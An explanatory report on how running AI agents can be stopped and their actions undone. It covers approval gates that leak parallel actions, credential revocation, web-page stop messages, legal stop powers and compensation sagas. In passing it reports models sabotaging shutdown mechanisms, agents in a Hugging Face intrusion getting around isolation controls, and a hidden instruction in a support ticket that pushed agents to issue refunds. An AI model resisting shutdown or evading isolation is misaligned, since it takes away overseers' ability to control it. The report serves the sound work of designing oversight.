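Both American state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, but National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* states that smaller frontier developers must report incidents too. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

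Both states require reports of "critical safety incidents". These include the loss of control of a model, or the theft of its weights, if someone dies or is injured as a result. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. California's statute also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

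California lets members of the public report such incidents as well. New York's public records law exempts the reports the state receives, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The exemption may make companies more candid, but other developers will learn from the reports only if the state publishes lessons from them.

None of the three laws would require anyone to report the glove purchase. Nobody was injured, the loss was €18,000, and buying workshop supplies is not among the AI Act's high-risk uses. EchoLeak would not have to be reported under these laws either unless it led to serious harm, because Article 73 does not cover a security flaw or a compromised agent in itself. The GDPR may still require a company to report a leak of personal data, whether or not an agent caused it. Even the intrusion at Hugging Face, which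 caused no known injuries, could have fallen under California's law only through its clause on deception.

The thresholds also apply to each incident separately. If one popular agent made 10,000 purchasing mistakes of €18,000 each, the losses would total €180 million, but nobody would have to report any of the mistakes under these laws.

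## How can a running agent be stopped from outside?

Someone usually has to stop an agent before anyone has traced it or explained what went wrong, because an agent can do a lot before a company has to report an incident. EU law allows up to 15 days to report a serious incident, and the agents inside Hugging Face's systems took 7,677 actions in a single day. Who may lawfully order a stop is a separate question from whether the stop works.

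| Mechanism | Where it acts | Who can use it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | Harness, or a separate checkpoint | Operator or user | Actions that don't pass through the gate |
| Cancellation or timeout | Harness | Operator or user | A tool that has already started |
| Revocation of credentials | The system that issues them and the services that accept them | Operator or service | Sub-agents, queued jobs, other tokens |
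| Closing a channel for agents | Service | Service | Agents that use the ordinary website |
| Cutting network or computing access | Operating system, network or cloud host | Operator, host or target | Jobs already handed to other machines |
| Stop message | Web pages that the agent reads | Website owner | Agents that ignore the message or never read it |

An approval gate is one kind of oversight layer. Chan and colleagues define an oversight layer as a monitor that detects when someone should intervene and an interface for doing so. The person who intervenes can reject an action or give the agent information it lacks, such as what it may not do. Someone other than the user can fill this role, such as a manager who reviews the actions of employees' agents. An automated system can take over if there are too many alerts for people to handle. Banks already work this way when unusual activity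 triggers an account freeze.

### What a pause or cancel button should guarantee

An operator who clicks "reject" expects the action not to happen. Khan turned expectations of this kind into four guarantees:

1. While a run waits for approval, none of the actions that the operator meant to hold back takes effect.
2. A rejected action never takes effect.
3. When a run resumes after a pause, no action happens twice.
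4. Once the software reports a cancellation or timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

No vendor formally promises all this, but the function names and documentation suggest it. Khan tested six frameworks (ready-made software for building a harness) using small programs that contained no language model, so any failure came from the framework. Each program logged when an action took effect.

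| Framework | Parallel action ran during an approval pause | Action ran twice after resuming | Action took effect after cancellation | Action took effect despite a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
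| CrewAI | Has no gate before actions | Not tested | Yes | Yes, before the software reported the timeout |

Whether a cancellation worked often depended on details an operator would not see. Three of the Python frameworks could cleanly cancel a tool running on the framework's own thread, but not the same tool running on a separate thread.

The first column matters most because it concerns the main purpose of an approval gate. Suppose the purchasing agent in the glove example requests approval for the order and emails the old supplier in the same step. The framework runs these as parallel branches and pauses only the one that needs approval, so the other sends the email. By the time the firm's owner clicks "reject", the supplier already has the email.

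Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled in parallel with the approval request in the same step took effect during the pause. None of the 694 actions that came in later steps or depended on the approval took effect during the pause. A faster response from the owner would not stop the parallel actions, because they finish within the step that raised the request, before anyone can answer.

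Letting other branches continue is often useful, for instance when they only look things up, but it is a failure when one of them does something the operator meant to hold back.

### How often models trigger the failure

The failure can occur only when a model requests several actions at once. Khan ran four models in LangGraph on three tasks likely to produce this pattern, with 100 runs per model on each task. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, the model requested a consequential action alongside a harmless lookup, and the consequential action took effect during the approval pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these runs, Llama 3.3 70B for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26. DeepSeek's model never produced the pattern.

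The test program always put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on the other, so a leak was almost certain once the model bundled its requests. The 18% figure therefore measures how often these models bundle requests on tasks that encourage bundling, and is weak evidence of how often approval gates fail in everyday use.

On more ordinary tasks, the models mostly avoided the pattern. Khan examined GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for shops and airlines. The models requested an action that would need approval in 71 turns, and none of those turns also included a harmless lookup. The models tended to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time. GPT-4o requested two or more changes at once in 9 of its 52 turns with such an action, but Claude never did.

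This caution depends on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent parts, such as deploying software and announcing it, the model requested both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also get a model to request actions together. Khan used a support ticket to hide an instruction to issue a refund, and across four models, 121 of 400 runs included a request for the refund alongside lookups. In all 121, the refund went through during the pause.

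Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, such as cancelled runs that kept going, but none from a user whose action had executed during an approval pause. Users might not notice when this happens, or might blame the tool.

### A gate outside the framework

The checkpoint that Khan built to repair these failures is called SoundGate. A short wrapper around each tool, 22 lines long in Python, sends the gate the identity of the run and a key that names the action. The gate then applies these rules in order:

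1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse the duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The framework still runs its branches in parallel, but the wrapper around the email tool now waits for an answer. With the gate in place, no actions leaked in any of the 1,200 live runs or the 400 runs with the hidden refund instruction.

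The gate also has to let legitimate work through. In 20 τ-bench tasks with automatic approval, it released all 20 changes the agent requested. The median delay was 1.1 milliseconds per change, and the tasks lasted more than half a minute. Twenty tasks are too few to show whether the gate affects how often an agent succeeds.

Each new payment needs its own key, because the gate will refuse a second payment with the same key. A repeated payment must carry the same key as the original, or the gate will treat it as new and release it.

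All of this works only if every action passes through the gate. If a developer forgets to wrap one tool, that tool acts without permission and nobody is warned. Khan therefore used Linux settings that let a tool's process connect only to the gate, so an unwrapped tool gets an error when it tries to reach the internet. Files and shared memory need separate restrictions, which Khan also demonstrated, but only on Linux.

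If the gate breaks down, the wrappers block every action, and legitimate work stops until someone restores the gate. That is reasonable for payments but may be too disruptive for trivial actions.

### When people approve everything

A gate that reliably blocks rejected actions helps only if someone rejects the right ones. Anthropic's testers caught only 14% of dangerous commands, and they caught fewer as the session went on. Chan and colleagues expect people to ignore alerts that are too frequent or too complex.

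*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

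*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that even a clear description of an action may not include the information needed to judge it. For example, the firm's owner might approve a payment of €18,000 to a glove seller if the prompt didn't show that the original request was for 40 cartons.

Asking users to write rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a user study in which agents took 148 actions that went too far with such rules in place. Users had approved 133 of them when prompted. Only 26 of the 140 rules settled in advance whether an action was allowed, and the rest told the agent to ask.

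*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways to reduce permission prompts. A user can approve a whole plan instead of each step, or choose "always allow", which quietly widens what the agent may do. Software can also approve everything inside a sandbox, which is safe only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. Showing people only the risky actions could provide both security and fewer prompts, but the paper found no product that did this in May 2026. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that in commercial agents, the only alternative to asking the user is often to let a language model decide, which gives the user little control.

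Software that learned from past approvals could make this problem worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. It suggests that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action, which would help people save their attention for the actions that matter most.

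### Why revoking one credential may not be enough

Revocation takes away the credentials or permissions an agent needs, so it can work even when the harness ignores a cancellation. But a long-running agent may have already passed its authority on. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that reserves something with an outside provider and queues a job to complete the reservation. The operator cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. But the queue has already accepted the job, so another machine picks it up and completes the reservation.

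Each of the operator's three observations was correct, but none covered the queue.

| What the operator observes | What it establishes | What may still act |
|---|---|---|
| The service acknowledges the cancellation | It has accepted or attempted the request | Sub-tasks, prepared actions, messages in transit |
| The process has exited | One program has ended | Remote tasks, scheduled jobs, queues |
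| The issuer has revoked the token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Tokens derived from it, permissions that services have stored, jobs already accepted |

Derived tokens are particularly hard to revoke when services can check them without contacting the issuer. An agent can give a sub-agent a token with narrower permissions, and the sub-agent can do the same for another. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) finds no clear way to pass a revocation down such a chain immediately. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, a standard for exchanging security notices, can report a revocation in near real time among systems that support it. As a fallback, an issuer can limit each credential to a fixed number of operations, such as three payments, because a fast agent can do a great deal before even a five-minute token expires.

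Revoking too much can also be harmful. *VERA* (2026) gives the example of a task agent that gets its authority from both a scheduling agent and a billing agent. If someone revokes the scheduling agent's grant, the task agent should lose only the authority that depended on that grant. The existing mechanisms that *VERA* compares don't define exactly which authority that is.

### When is a stop complete?

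Zhu and Wang define a completed stop in relation to one source of authority, such as the firm's original permission to buy supplies. It has four requirements:

- Every service on a fixed list has put up a barrier that rejects new actions under the withdrawn permission.
- The system has accounted for every action that a service accepted before its barrier went up.
- It has also accounted for every message in transit between services.
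- All remaining work has either ended or moved explicitly to another valid permission.

The last requirement lets a shared sub-agent keep working for its other principal without using the withdrawn authority. If the system finds a live job, the stop is incomplete. If evidence is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't make it a success. After a completed stop, some programs may still be running and earlier actions may not have been undone.

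To test the definition, Zhu and Wang wrote 17 cases, several of which involved an action scheduled before the stop. With cancellation alone, the service accepted the late action in both cases tested. Withdrawing the permission centrally, without a barrier at the service, also let the late action through. With both central withdrawal and the barrier, the service rejected the action in both cases. The barrier also held after a restart and against a process with out-of-date information.

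All 17 cases gave the expected result. They ran locally with simulated services, so the test supports the logic of the method but doesn't show that banks or cloud hosts would install such barriers. A service can't supply the necessary evidence if it offers no way to check, block or expire a pending action.

### Acknowledged, stored and not enforced

A revocation can also fail on its way to the systems that enforce it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide its progress into six stages:

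1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer's system queues a notice.
3. A receiving system acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiving system checks and stores it.
5. Every gateway that controls the agent's tool calls starts refusing them.
6. No further action takes effect during a set observation period.

Many systems could report success at the third or fourth stage. Liu and colleagues tested what this would miss by building a network with eight gateways and two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. They blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every revocation, but 112 of 225 calls took effect afterwards. The result was the same in all 60 repetitions. When the link worked, the gateways refused every call.

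The proportion is close to half because the broken link served half the gateways. It shows how much can go wrong after such a fault, not how often the fault occurs.

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a live agent that could choose its next step after each result. The agent made 145 changes to files and databases after the revocation when the link was broken. With normal enforcement, it attempted 31 calls after the revocation, but all of them failed and nothing changed. An operator therefore needs confirmation from the gateways that an agent has stopped, and ideally a check of the files and databases.

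### Closing a channel or cutting a connection

A service can refuse an agent's traffic even if it doesn't control the agent's credentials elsewhere. This is easier if agents use a separate channel, as Chan and colleagues propose. The channel could be a special interface or a reserved block of internet addresses. If malicious text started spreading between agents, the service could close the agent channel while people continued to use the website.

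The channel helps only if agents use it. A service could encourage them to do so by allowing more requests through it, but an agent that can operate an ordinary website could still use the site as a person would. The service could try to recognise such agents by their speed, though this might also restrict other automated software.

Cutting network access is cruder but doesn't require anyone to understand what the agent is planning. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) gives it as an example of a safety check that is easier than the agent's own task. Hugging Face ended the July intrusion by cutting network access. OpenAI began revoking affected credentials six days later, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the company's initial containment measures to the day after that.

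A network barrier can fail too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents in the same incident had got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet.

A cloud host can shut down the machine an agent runs on, and a model provider can stop answering the agent's calls. Without the model, the agent can't choose new actions, but programs it has already started may keep running. Lu therefore proposes a coordinated shutdown, in which the operator keeps a protected record of everything each agent starts, delegates or schedules. A controller uses the record to cancel the work, disable the schedules and revoke access. A separate program then checks for anything still running. Lu reports no test of this design.

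### Messages that tell an agent to stop

A website owner with no control over an agent or its credentials can still control what the agent reads on the site. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested whether text on a web page could make a harmful agent stop. Their benchmark, KillBench, contains 550 harmful requests in eight categories, including harassment and the collection of personal data. They placed a stop message on the second page each agent visited.

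The study compared four kinds of message across 13 combinations of agent and model. The rates below exclude runs in which the agent refused before reaching the message. The last column comes from a separate test of GPT-5.2 on 250 harmless tasks. With no message present, GPT-5.2 completed 79% of them.

| Kind of message | Harmful agents that halted at once, on average | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
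| Text developed by automated search | 47% | 22% |
| Handwritten instruction | 46% | 1% |
| Legal warning | 23% | 2% |
| Computer-optimised string of characters | 4% | 48% |

The best result for any combination was 98%, so a message can work very well against a particular agent. But when the operator had told the agent to ignore such messages, as a malicious operator has every reason to do, the text from automated search stopped only 16% of harmful agents and the handwritten instruction 8%.

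The messages also stopped agents doing legitimate work, since most of them didn't distinguish between harmful and harmless tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest placing the messages only where harm is most likely, such as on payment pages. That would limit the disruption but still block honest customers' agents from paying.

These rates are probably higher than a website owner would achieve, because the test ensured that every agent received the message. The test covered only web agents, ran each combination once and measured whether the agent halted, not whether it had caused harm. The method relies on the same weakness as prompt injection, so developers who teach agents to ignore instructions in web pages may make them ignore stop messages too.

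### When a stop does damage

Stopping an agent partway through a task can leave things worse than before the task began. If the purchasing agent stops after paying but before recording the payment, the firm's accounts are wrong and a restarted agent may pay again. Both versions of LangGraph that Khan tested rerun an interrupted step from its beginning, which is how the duplicate actions arose. SoundGate would block the second payment if it carried the same key as the first, but the missing record would still have to be added.

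Some actions have several commit points. For example, a shop may reserve money on a customer's card and collect it later. If someone rejects the collection, the reservation remains. Khan advises operators to decide which phase needs human approval, usually the irreversible one.

Stopping an agent can set off new actions. Lu's example is a program that starts a task when the agent stops sending it a regular signal. The operator has to disable that task before stopping the agent. If the agent runs a service that other people depend on, a trusted replacement has to take over first. If the record of the agent's work is incomplete, the operator may have to shut down unrelated tasks to be sure of stopping the harmful ones.

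These precautions take time, during which the agent can do more harm. Liu and colleagues list some intermediate options for when a revocation is uncertain: pause new tool calls until the gateways confirm it, check each call individually, or end only the affected part of the task. Their experiments don't show which is best, and Chan and colleagues leave open how to interrupt an agent gracefully.

Restarting the agent is risky because saved instructions, shared memory or changed settings may still contain whatever caused the harm. Lu recommends that people review all of these before the agent runs again.

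## Who may order an agent to be stopped?

A working stop mechanism is little help to people who have no right to use it. In the glove example, the firm has the right to shut down its own purchasing agent at any time. The old supplier might be the first to notice the harm, but it can only call the firm and ask it to stop the agent. The bank can refuse the payment but has no authority over the email.

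The law professor Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that a stop button needs rules around it, and that those rules must answer four questions:

- What can people interrupt, how quickly, and with what side effects?
- Who has the authority to order the stop?
- What evidence justifies it?
- Whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence?

### From escalators to agents

An escalator is the easiest case, because the danger is visible and anyone is allowed to press the red stop button. But people don't always press it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Stopping an escalator needlessly can also injure riders, so London's railway rules punish misuse of the button with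 a fine.

Stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause an explosion or a toxic leak. American law therefore leaves emergency shutdown to qualified operators, although another worker may be the first to spot the danger. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge the authority to order one.

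Stopping one train affects the trains behind it, so between stations a passenger alarm on a modern train alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. At London's Holland Park station in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm. It worked, but they saw no response and nobody told them it had worked. About thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

| System | Who may stop it | What justifies a stop | Whose knowledge counts |
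|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | Anyone present | A visible danger | Anyone's |
| Chemical plant | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Readings beyond limits set in advance | Trained staff's and officials' |
| Railway | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers decide | Signals defined in rule books | Passengers' and staff's |
| Agent | Developer, operator and infrastructure firms, each for its own part | Mostly the regulated firm's own judgement | Split among firms and users, with no set way to combine it |

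Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the harness, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Several firms may control these places, and none of those firms can stop everything alone.

An agent may also resist being stopped. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, although the rate of such resistance was about 16% in a benchmark of more realistic situations. Agents can also be too obedient. One shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. Something other than the agent therefore has to check who is giving the order and whether that person is entitled to give it.

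### What stopped AI systems in recorded incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents. Perez excluded 187 in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213. In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system.

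Companies themselves decided on 76 of the 241 stops. Microsoft, for example, withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day after it began posting racist messages. Government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems, and automatic cutoffs stopped the remaining 32.

These counts depend on what qualifies as a stop. A shopping mall withdrew its security robots within days of one hitting a child, but the study records no stop because the harm was already over. It does count Uber's decision to suspend its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian.

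The coders did not judge a stop impossible in any of the 1,213 incidents. If nobody stopped the system, they recorded whether a stop had been available and, if it hadn't, what was missing, either legal authority to require the use of existing technology or the technology itself. The table is derived from Perez's totals and percentages.

| Kind of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
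|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

For non-agentic systems, the usual problem was that no one had the legal authority to stop them. American courts, for example, kept using COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, for years after its racial skew became public, and no other institution withdrew it.

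Legal authority was missing in only 5 of the 82 unstopped incidents involving agentic systems. Perez emphasises the 30 in which the technology was missing, but in the other 47 a stop was available and nobody used it. The figure of 47 may be too high, because Perez put many of the cases on which the coders disagreed in this category.

The study contains little evidence about agents that send emails or make payments. Of the 30 agentic incidents with missing technology, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents.

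The result for other systems depends heavily on one coding rule, which classed harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Perez acknowledges, however, that platforms can't yet screen such content reliably. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases in which legal authority was missing. If all 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share of gaps would fall from 80% to 41%.

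Before Perez settled their disagreements, the two models agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91% of incidents, on what had stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, since most incidents ended without a stop. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. There is no such figure for the distinction between legal and technical gaps. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, and recoded five.

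The finding that most incidents ended without a stop is more reliable. Of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 83% ended without one. But the finding covers only reported incidents, which will include few successful stops. Deepfakes attract publicity, while a bank blocking an agent's payment rarely makes the news.

### Seven binding rules out of forty

Perez also examined forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI. Only seven include a binding requirement to stop something or to make stopping possible.

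| Instrument | Who may order a stop or must carry one out | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Operators suspend their own use; authorities can have systems or models withdrawn | A risk or a breach of the rules |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central agency can request an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | The science minister can order a company to end a violation | A breach found by an investigation |
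| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers and providers must act; state agencies can require suspension | A serious incident |
| China, Generative AI Interim Measures | Providers must stop illegal content; regulators can suspend the service | Illegal content; refusal to correct a violation, or a serious one |
| China, Human-like Interactive AI Measures | Providers must limit or stop the service; regulators can order it to end | A major security threat; refusal to correct a violation, or a serious one |
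| California, AI Transparency Act | The provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours | The customer has removed the system's ability to label its output |

Only the EU's Act, Korea's law on informatization and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a system that is already running. The other laws mostly allow a service to be suspended or its use restricted. The voluntary safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI allow for delaying a model's development or release but don't provide for halting one already in use.

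Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in a way for a human overseer to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state, which the Act doesn't define. The operator assigns the overseer. The Act gives no public authority the power to use this function. National authorities can have a dangerous system recalled, which may include disabling it, but the company may first get up to 15 working days to correct the problem.

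Under Article 26, an operator must suspend its own use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. The provider writes those instructions, and the operator has no independent way to inspect the model. The suspension doesn't affect the provider's other customers.

Articles 14 and 26, like the Act's reporting duty, would not cover the purchasing agent. The EU has also delayed both articles by postponing its high-risk rules. An outsider can complain to an authority about a breach of the Act, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account.

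### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States has no law designed for stopping a running AI system, but in June 2026 its government caused one to be stopped on a very large scale. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was available only to selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure firms.

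Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. The order was an export control, a measure that restricts foreign access to sensitive technology. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The government pointed to a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The order remains unpublished, so Perez's description of it relies on Anthropic's statement and press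 reports.

Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the bypass, after which access returned in stages. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The stop was quick, but it cut off agents that were doing nothing wrong, and outsiders can't judge whether the evidence justified it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, would create a dedicated power to order a stop. It covers companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system that cost over $100 million in computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

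The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include loss of control, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, then confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would verify this, and disobeying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

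The bill's definition of loss of control covers any case in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum amount of damage. Read literally, it could include the glove purchase if the agent ran on a covered model, because the agent followed the seller's instructions instead of the firm's. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI might have argued that this exclusion covered the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in a test.

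As far as the public record shows, the bill had not become law by early October. Perez reports that the House referred it to a subcommittee. The bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu, urged Congress in August to pass it by the end of the year (*'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

### Fast orders and wrongful stops

A regulator that waits for proof may act too late. In March 2019, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of a second fatal crash, before investigators had established the cause. It let the planes fly again only after a software change and new pilot training.

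The ban on deepwater drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill shows the opposite danger. A federal court blocked the six-month ban because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew the ban and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court ruled that this did not violate the first court's order. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A company can therefore win in court and still bear most of the cost of being stopped.

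Perez proposes an emergency power over firms that provide computing, host models or carry agents' requests to tools. An agency could order these firms to interrupt specified agent activity to avert serious, imminent harm. The order would have to give reasons, limit disruption to other users and set conditions for restarting. It would expire after a short period unless the agency again showed it was necessary. Those affected could get a prompt review.

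This power could be used earlier than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, which requires an incident to have happened. Acting earlier could prevent more harm, but it would make wrongful stops more likely and harder to prove, since nobody can observe the harm that a stop prevented.

Automatic expiry may therefore protect companies better than a right to go to court. Under the bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer, but the stop would stay in force. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The Fable withdrawal lasted 19 days, so a similar stop could end before a court ruled on it. An expiry date would force the department to justify the stop again while it still mattered. In a real emergency, renewing the order should not be difficult.

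Hospitals, banks and utilities could also limit the damage from a wrongful stop by keeping a minimum service running without AI, and Perez would make this a legal duty. The proposal does not settle who should pay for losses from such a stop.

### Cancelling credentials when legal authority ends

Public orders are for serious danger. More often, a principal will want to end its own agent's authority, but this doesn't automatically free the principal from responsibility for what the agent does next. Under common law, a principal who has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to someone who deals with it in good faith without knowing that the authority has ended. English judges applied this rule to a human agent in *Drew v Nunn* in 1879.

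*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking the legal and technical steps. A public registry would tie each agent to a responsible person or company, and every credential the agent used would derive from a signed legal instrument setting out the agent's authority. Ending that authority would cancel all those credentials, including any the agent had passed to sub-agents. If the glove firm withdrew its agent's authority to buy, software at the bank and the seller would receive the revocation and refuse the agent's further requests.

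The system would record when the agent's authority ended, when each service received the revocation and when the agent stopped. These times could help a court decide who should bear the loss from an order the agent placed after its authority ended. Contracts could also state that a recorded revocation counts as notice, so a seller could not easily claim to have relied on the old authority. Applying that rule to people who had not signed such a contract would require new legislation.

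Such a revocation can still arrive late, and until it does, a service may accept any credential that hasn't expired. Contracts may also require a notice period before the revocation takes effect, during which the agent could keep sending money. Blycha and colleagues have yet to test the design. Revoking credentials also wouldn't stop an unregistered copy of the agent, because the copy never received any from the registered one. Services that require registration would refuse the copy, but it could continue to act everywhere else.

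## How are an agent's actions undone?

Stopping the purchasing agent in the glove example does not undo the order it placed, the payment it made or the email it sent. Someone still has to work backwards through these actions. They changed both the agent's memory and the outside world, and restoring one does not restore the other.

### Restoring the agent or restoring the world

An agent's memory is mostly text: the instructions, tool calls and results that the model receives before it chooses its next action. Software can restore an earlier version of this memory by deleting everything after a chosen point. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) therefore treats the memory as always restorable and the state of the world as only partly restorable.

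Restoring the purchasing agent's memory to the moment before the €18,000 payment leaves the agent with no record of paying, but the seller still has the money. If the seller instead cancels the order and the agent's memory stays as it was, the agent may keep planning around a delivery that won't arrive.

Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken an unwanted action that only compensation can offset, no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensating. The proof follows almost directly from their definitions. In practice, it means that a better model or planner can't reduce that cost after the fact, but better tools can, for instance when a service adds a way to cancel.

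### Checkpoints, transactions and sagas

A checkpoint is a saved copy of some state, such as the files in a folder, that software can later restore. Restoring it brings back deleted files, reverses edits and removes new files. This works only for what the checkpoint includes, and it also discards any changes other people made after the checkpoint was saved.

A transaction groups several database changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Suppose a program moves ten cartons between two warehouses by subtracting ten from one total and adding ten to the other. The database treats both changes as provisional until the program commits them. If the program crashes after the first change but before the second, the database discards the first, so nobody has to work out how to reverse it.

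Transactions suit short tasks within one database. A long transaction can severely slow a busy system or force it to roll back other work too, as Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*. An ordinary database transaction also can't recall an email that the agent has already sent.

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga as an alternative. A saga breaks a long transaction into short ones that commit immediately, and pairs each step with a compensating step. If T₁ to Tₖ have taken effect and the task then fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

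T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁.

The order in which a system undoes steps matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. The drawback of committing steps early is that other people can see and use the intermediate results before the system reverses them.

### Undoing a sale in four steps

Suppose a shop's AI sales agent mistakes a customer's question for an order. It creates a customer record, reserves stock, charges the customer's card $400 and emails a confirmation. By the time an employee notices the mistake an hour later, the customer has read the email and a colleague has added a phone number to the customer record.

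The first two steps changed the shop's own database, so the agent could have made them in one transaction. The payment company and the mail gateway are outside that database, so the shop needs a saga. It starts with the last step:

| Step to undo | Compensating step | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Send the confirmation | Send a correction | The customer has read the first email |
| 3. Charge $400 | Refund $400 | The payment company keeps its $12 fee |
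| 2. Reserve stock | Release the stock | Nothing, unless the shop turned away another buyer |
| 1. Create the customer record | Delete the record or mark it inactive | The colleague's edit, which deletion would destroy |

The customer gets the full $400 back. The shop received only $388 after the fee, so it loses $12 even though every compensating step succeeded. If the shop had deleted the customer record first, the refund might have failed, because the refund program may need the record to find the payment.

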